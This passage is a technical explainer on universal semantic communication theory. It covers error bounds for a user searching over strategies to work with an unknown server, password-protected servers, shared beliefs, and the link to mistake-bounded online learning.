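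Returning to earlier strategies also fixes a problem that the published proof doesn't address. Robust achievement requires success from every starting state, including those in which the user's memory records that it has already reached U₅. If only U₂ works with the server, a user that starts at U₅ and only moves forward will never reach it. Repeating the list brings the user back to U₂. A designer who can reset the user's memory before each run doesn't need this precaution, and Goldreich and colleagues consider such a reset feasible in many cases.

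The repetition makes the search longer. U₄ now first comes up in tenth place, after nine other tries instead of three.

### Counting the errors

The theorem guarantees that the errors end but does not limit their number, because a weakly safe test may take arbitrarily long to reject. To get a limit, the designer needs the stricter form of strong safety, which requires the test to react within a bounded time unless the run contains only a bounded number of errors. Suppose for simplicity that safety and viability both hold with certainty and that the user goes through the list once.

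A strategy Uⱼ that fails can cause up to Bⱼ errors during its grace period. After the next error, the test rejects Uⱼ within Bⱼ rounds if the error was a failure and within 2Bⱼ rounds if it was a stall, so at most 2Bⱼ more errors can occur. The total is about 3Bⱼ errors, and Goldreich and colleagues use the looser bound of 4Bⱼ.

The strategy Uᵢ that works can also cause up to Bᵢ errors during its grace period. After that its test never rejects, so strong safety allows at most Bᵢ more. The user therefore makes at most

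2Bᵢ + 4(B₁ + B₂ + … + Bᵢ₋₁)

errors. If the fourth strategy is the first that works and all the bounds are 5, this comes to 10 + 4 × 15 = 70.

If the tests are only probably right, the limit on errors is larger, and the bounds mustn't grow too quickly along the list. Let ε be the probability that a test goes wrong. Each time the user wrongly leaves the right strategy, it must go through a longer stretch of the list before it returns. Goldreich and colleagues require Bᵢ₊₁ < Bᵢ/(2ε), so that the number of errors made on these detours grows more slowly than the probability of the detours shrinks. For ε = 1/3, each bound must be less than 1.5 times the one before, and for ε = 1/10, less than five times. They give a limit of 12 times the sum of the bounds up to Bᵢ. This seems too low for long lists, because it counts each strategy once although the user visits the early ones many times. The number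 of errors stays proportional to the bounds, but with a larger constant.

The second version of the theorem covers servers with which the right strategy's test rejects only a limited number of times, though some rejections may come very late. The user counts rejections from the start, with no grace period, and leaves Uᵢ when the count exceeds Bᵢ. Strong safety guarantees a rejection only within Bᵢ rounds of an error, so Bᵢ errors in a row may produce only one rejection. A failing strategy can therefore cause roughly Bᵢ² errors, many more than in the first version, before the user has seen enough rejections to leave it.

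| What limits the right strategy's rejections | Each failing strategy | Working strategy | Total if the fourth works and all bounds are 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| They stop by round Bᵢ | at most 4Bⱼ = 20 errors | at most 2Bᵢ = 10 | 3 × 20 + 10 = 70 |
| There are at most Bᵢ of them | at most 3Bⱼ² = 75 errors | at most 2Bᵢ² = 50 | 3 × 75 + 50 = 275 |

The second version can still be the better choice. If a good server makes its fifth and last mistake in round 10,000, the first version needs a grace period of 10,000 rounds, and a wrong strategy could make 10,000 errors before the user looked at its test. A user that counts rejections abandons that strategy at the sixth rejection.

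### Why one-shot searches need stricter tests

For a one-shot goal, the user tries strategies until a test approves, and then stops. It can't take back a false approval, and every try is another chance for one. In 20 rounds of the proof that two graphs aren't isomorphic, a lying server wins approval with probability 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million. If the user makes a million independent tries, the probability of at least one false approval is

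1 − (1 − 2⁻²⁰)^1,000,000 ≈ 61%.

The user can prevent this by making the test stricter as the search goes on. To keep the total probability of a false approval at most δ, the user runs the test at try i so that it wrongly approves with probability at most δ/(i(i + 1)), whatever happened in earlier tries. Since 1/(i(i + 1)) equals 1/i − 1/(i + 1), these bounds add up to at most δ over any number of tries. For the graph proof with δ = 2⁻²⁰, the user needs the following number of rounds.

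| Try | False approval allowed | Rounds of the proof |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 2 million | 21 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a trillion | 40 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in a billion billion | 60 |

This takes few extra rounds with the graph proof, because each one halves the risk. The strict test that hides one real question among N known ones has a risk of 1/(N + 1). To keep the total risk below 1%, the user would need about 100 million known questions at try 1,000, compared with 27 rounds of the graph proof.

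A stricter test must also remain viable. A server that errs 5% of the time has only about a 5% chance of passing 60 rounds, unless the user takes the majority of several answers to each question.

A one-shot strategy may also run forever without passing the test, so the user can't wait for each one to finish. Juba therefore uses Leonid Levin's search method. In phase k, the user runs every ℓ-bit program for up to 2^(k−ℓ) steps, so shorter programs run for longer. If no program is the beginning of another, a phase takes at most 2ᵏ steps in total. A strategy with an ℓ-bit program that needs T steps, including its test, then succeeds after at most 4 × 2^ℓ × T steps. For a 20-bit program, that is about four million times as long as the strategy takes on its own. This factor depends on the server, not on the size of the question, and it doubles with each additional bit of program length.

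### Passwords and the limits of any search

A cleverer search method can't always avoid this exponential overhead. For any helpful server S and ℓ-bit string x, the password-protected version Sₓ removes x from the front of any message that begins with it and treats the rest as S would. It ignores every other message and replies only with empty ones. Sₓ is as helpful as S, because a user that works with S also works with Sₓ if it puts x in front of everything it sends.

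**Theorem.** If no user makes any progress on a compact goal without a server's help, then for every user and every length ℓ, there is an ℓ-bit password x such that the user makes at least 2^((ℓ−3)/2) errors on average with Sₓ. If the running verdict is never undecided, the lower bound becomes 2^(ℓ−2).

Suppose first that the verdict is never undecided, so every round without help is a failure. Choose x at random from the 2^ℓ possible passwords. Until the user sends a message that begins with x, the server sends it only empty messages, which contain no information about x. Each of the user's messages begins with only one string of ℓ bits, so it tries at most one password per round. It therefore finds x within m rounds with probability at most m/2^ℓ, which is 1/2 for m = 2^(ℓ−1). So with probability at least 1/2 the user makes 2^(ℓ−1) errors, and on average it makes at least 2^(ℓ−2). Since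 this is an average over all the passwords, at least one of them causes that many.

If the verdict can be undecided, not every unsuccessful round counts as an error. A referee can space out the failures and leave the rounds between them undecided, but if the failures are rare, some of the gaps are long enough to count as stalls. Goldreich and colleagues conclude that m rounds without success contain at least √m errors, which gives the weaker bound.

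For a 20-bit password, the user makes at least 262,144 errors if the verdict is never undecided, and at least 362 in general. Trying the 1,048,576 passwords one after another, with perfect tests and bounds of 5, causes at most about 21 million errors. A better search could therefore reduce the number of errors by a factor of up to 80, but it would still grow exponentially with the password's length.

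This can happen even if the server's designer didn't intend a password. Juba points out that many protocols begin with a "magic string" that identifies them, and that a server may ignore any message without it. *Efficient Semantic Communication via Compatible Beliefs* (Juba and Sudan, 2011) gives the example of PostScript printers, which expect a file to begin with "%!PS-Adobe", a string of ten characters, or 80 bits. If the class contained a printer for every 80-bit string, the user would get at least 2⁷⁸ misprints (about 3 × 10²³) with some printer.

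Juba and Sudan also state a one-shot version for PSPACE-complete problems. If a user could solve such a problem in polynomial time with every password-protected version of a server, even when the passwords were only slightly longer than log n bits, then PSPACE would equal BPP. This is because the user would not have time to find most of the passwords, so it would be solving the problem almost without help.

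Goldreich and colleagues present their search as proof that a universal user exists, and they don't recommend implementing it. To search faster, the designer has to know enough about the servers to rule out most of the passwords.

### Trying likely strategies first

Juba and Sudan suggest using what people expect of each other's designs. They assume that whoever designed the server S had certain users in mind, and they represent these users by a probability distribution Q over user strategies, which they call the server's belief. Let T be the average time a user drawn from Q takes to reach the goal. The user has its own distribution P, which describes the strategies a typical server is likely to support, and can sample from it efficiently.

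The agreement α between the two distributions is the sum, over all strategies, of the smaller of the two probabilities. In this invented example, α = 20% + 10% = 30%.

| Strategy | Server's belief Q | User's belief P | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send PDF | 70% | 20% | 20% |
| Send PostScript | 30% | 10% | 10% |
| Send another format | 0% | 70% | 0% |

The user draws strategies from P and tries each for a limited time. Juba and Sudan prove that it reaches the goal in time polynomial in T/α, and a short calculation shows why. A strategy drawn from Q takes longer than 2T/α with probability at most α/2, since otherwise the average would exceed T. Changing from Q to P can lower the probability of any event by at most 1 − α. A strategy drawn from P therefore succeeds within 2T/α steps with probability at least (1 − α/2) − (1 − α) = α/2. The user needs at most 2/α draws on average,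 which makes 4T/α² steps. If T is 1,000 steps and α is 30%, that is about 44,000 steps. (The user doesn't know T or α, so it has to raise its time limit gradually, which adds to the cost.)

The user's guesses don't have to be very good. A designer who is unsure which of two views about natural protocols is right can give each half the probability. The mixture keeps at least half the agreement of the better view, so the search slows down by only a constant factor.

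The model also distinguishes secret passwords from magic strings. If a server's owner picks a random 20-bit password to keep strangers out, a user that considers all passwords equally likely has an agreement of about one in a million, so the search is slow, as the owner intended. A string that everyone in the field would think of has a high probability under both distributions, so the user finds it quickly.

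The result is only useful if servers can support many users. Juba and Sudan prove that a single server can efficiently help exponentially many user protocols, and they compare such a server to a laptop's USB driver, which quickly identifies whatever device someone plugs in. But in his 2013 survey, Juba says nobody knows how to design servers that work well with natural families of user strategies for nontrivial goals. Juba and Vempala add that for endless goals, this method gives no finite limit on the number of errors.

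They also show that the user needs a shared belief. Suppose that for every distribution over strategies, the class contains some server with which a strategy drawn from that distribution has at most a 0.1% chance of making headway within the time limit. Then for any schedule of tries, there is some server with which the user needs at least 334 tries to have an even chance of making headway. This remains true if the user adapts its schedule, as long as all the servers look the same until the user makes headway.

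### Learning a simple strategy

In the searches described so far, a rejection rules out only the strategy the user was following. A rejection can rule out many more if the user's messages are very short and the test reacts at once.

Suppose each session lasts one round and the user replies to each incoming message with a single bit. The right strategy is one of 1,048,576 known rules for choosing that bit, and the test always accepts its replies. For each message, the user works out what every remaining rule would reply and sends the more common reply. If the test rejects that reply, every rule that gave it is wrong, so the user can discard at least half of the remaining rules. After at most 20 rejections, only the right rule is left.

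This method fails against a 20-bit password because a message can then begin in 1,048,576 ways instead of two, and each wrong guess excludes only one. A server could spread its password over 20 one-bit messages, but the user would then have to track its place in the password, which these rules can't do because they have no memory.

Computer scientists study the same task under the name mistake-bounded on-line learning. In each trial, a learner receives an input, predicts the value of an unknown function from a known class, and finds out whether the prediction was right. A learner has mistake bound m if it makes at most m mistakes on any sequence of inputs. It is conservative if it changes its state only after a mistake.

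Juba and Vempala prove that finding a strategy is equivalent to online learning with a mistake bound when the goal has one-round sessions, the allowed strategies have no memory, and the test has safety and viability bounds of one round. A conservative learner with mistake bound m can be turned into a universal user that makes at most m + 1 errors. Conversely, a universal user that makes at most m errors with any such test can be turned into a learner with mistake bound m.

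The first half of the proof treats the right strategy as the unknown function. Viability ensures that the test approves whenever the learner's reply matches the right strategy's, so every rejection marks a mistake, and there are at most m rejections. The test may also approve a reply that differs from the right strategy's, but this can't mislead a conservative learner, because it doesn't react to approvals. By safety, every error leads to a rejection unless only one more error is going to occur. This exception accounts for the extra error.

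In the example with a million rules, the user therefore makes at most 21 errors. But it has to evaluate all the remaining rules in every round, which is impossible for larger classes. Juba and Vempala give an efficient method for linear threshold strategies, where the incoming message is a list of n numbers. The user multiplies each number by a fixed weight, adds the results, and replies 1 if the sum reaches a threshold. With ten numbers and weights of up to 1,023 possible values each, there are more than 10³³ such strategies. Each mistake gives a condition that the right weights satisfy and the current ones don't, so the user can look for new weights among those that meet every condition so far. The number of mistakes grows at most in proportion to n²(b + log n), where b is the weights' length in bits. This confirmed a conjecture by Goldreich and colleagues that simple strategies would allow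 a search with overhead polynomial in the length of the strategy's description.

The method doesn't extend far. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, most natural classes of rules with one-bit replies have no efficient learner. Longer replies can also force many errors. Juba and Vempala show that if any of |Y| possible replies to a message could be the right one, depending on the server, then for every user some server causes at least |Y|/3 errors with probability at least 1/2. For 20-bit replies, that is about 350,000 errors.

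More informative feedback can make such problems manageable. Suppose the right reply is a linear function of a 20-bit message, so that each bit of the reply is the sum, without carrying, of certain bits of the message. With only approvals and rejections, every user makes at least about 524,000 errors in the worst case. If each rejection also identifies one wrong bit in the reply, the user learns an equation that the right function satisfies. It needs at most 20 such equations for each of the reply's 20 bits, so it makes at most 400 errors. Improving the feedback may therefore help a designer more than improving the search.

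### What the search assumes about recovery

All these methods assume that wrong tries do no lasting damage, as the definition of a helpful server requires. A cash machine that keeps the card after three wrong PINs works for anyone who knows the PIN, but it isn't helpful in this sense, so the theorem on universal users doesn't apply to it.

Under Goldreich and colleagues' refined definition, the designer can exclude starting states from which recovery is impossible, but only if the search never leads to them. For the cash machine, the list of strategies could include at most two wrong PINs, and the user could try each only once.

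One-shot goals raise the same problem in the world itself. If a printer holds a single sheet of paper and the user's first attempt wastes it on the wrong format, no later strategy can print the page. This is true even if the user waits for a positive test result before announcing that it has finished.

Even a server that always recovers must do so within the grace period, so the designer should set each Bᵢ according to the worst state the other strategies on the list can leave behind.

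### Practising on small tasks

Some errors matter less than others, and the user may be able to make most of them in practice sessions. Goldreich and colleagues define goals with exploration sessions, where the user can ask the world to start a practice session on a task the user chooses. The world handles it like a real session, but the practice doesn't affect the real tasks.

After each real session, the user runs practice sessions until practice has taken up more than half of all rounds so far, working through the possible tasks from smallest to largest. Each rejection of a strategy, whether in practice or in a real session, has a weight of 1/Bᵢ, where Bᵢ is the bound given by the task's size. The user leaves the strategy when these weights add up to more than 1.

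This helps because a bad strategy usually fails on small tasks as well as large ones. Let s be a size such that every failing strategy is rejected often enough on tasks of size up to s that the user abandons it. The number of errors then depends on the number of these small tasks, and no longer on the size of the real tasks.

In an invented example, the tasks are strings of bits, and there are 14 strings of one to three bits. The first three strategies each collect enough rejections on these strings, and the fourth makes no mistakes. By the count in Goldreich and colleagues' proof, the user makes at most 4 × 14 = 56 errors during practice and at most 56 more in real sessions, for a total of 112. Now suppose the user doesn't practice, the real tasks have 1,000 bits, and each bound equals the task's length. The version that counts rejections then gives a limit of 2 × 1,000² + 3 × 3 × 1,000²,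 or 11 million errors.

The user makes few errors on real tasks because a large task takes at least as many rounds as a small one. While it practices on small tasks, it has time for at most about as many large real ones.

The result requires that all the servers respond to the same reset message and that every strategy resets the server at the start of each session. Otherwise the server might behave differently in practice sessions than on the real task, or remember what happened in them. There must also be only finitely many tasks of each size, and larger tasks must take at least as many rounds as smaller ones. If the wrong strategies fail only on large tasks, the user must first practise on many small ones, and the number of tasks often grows exponentially with size.
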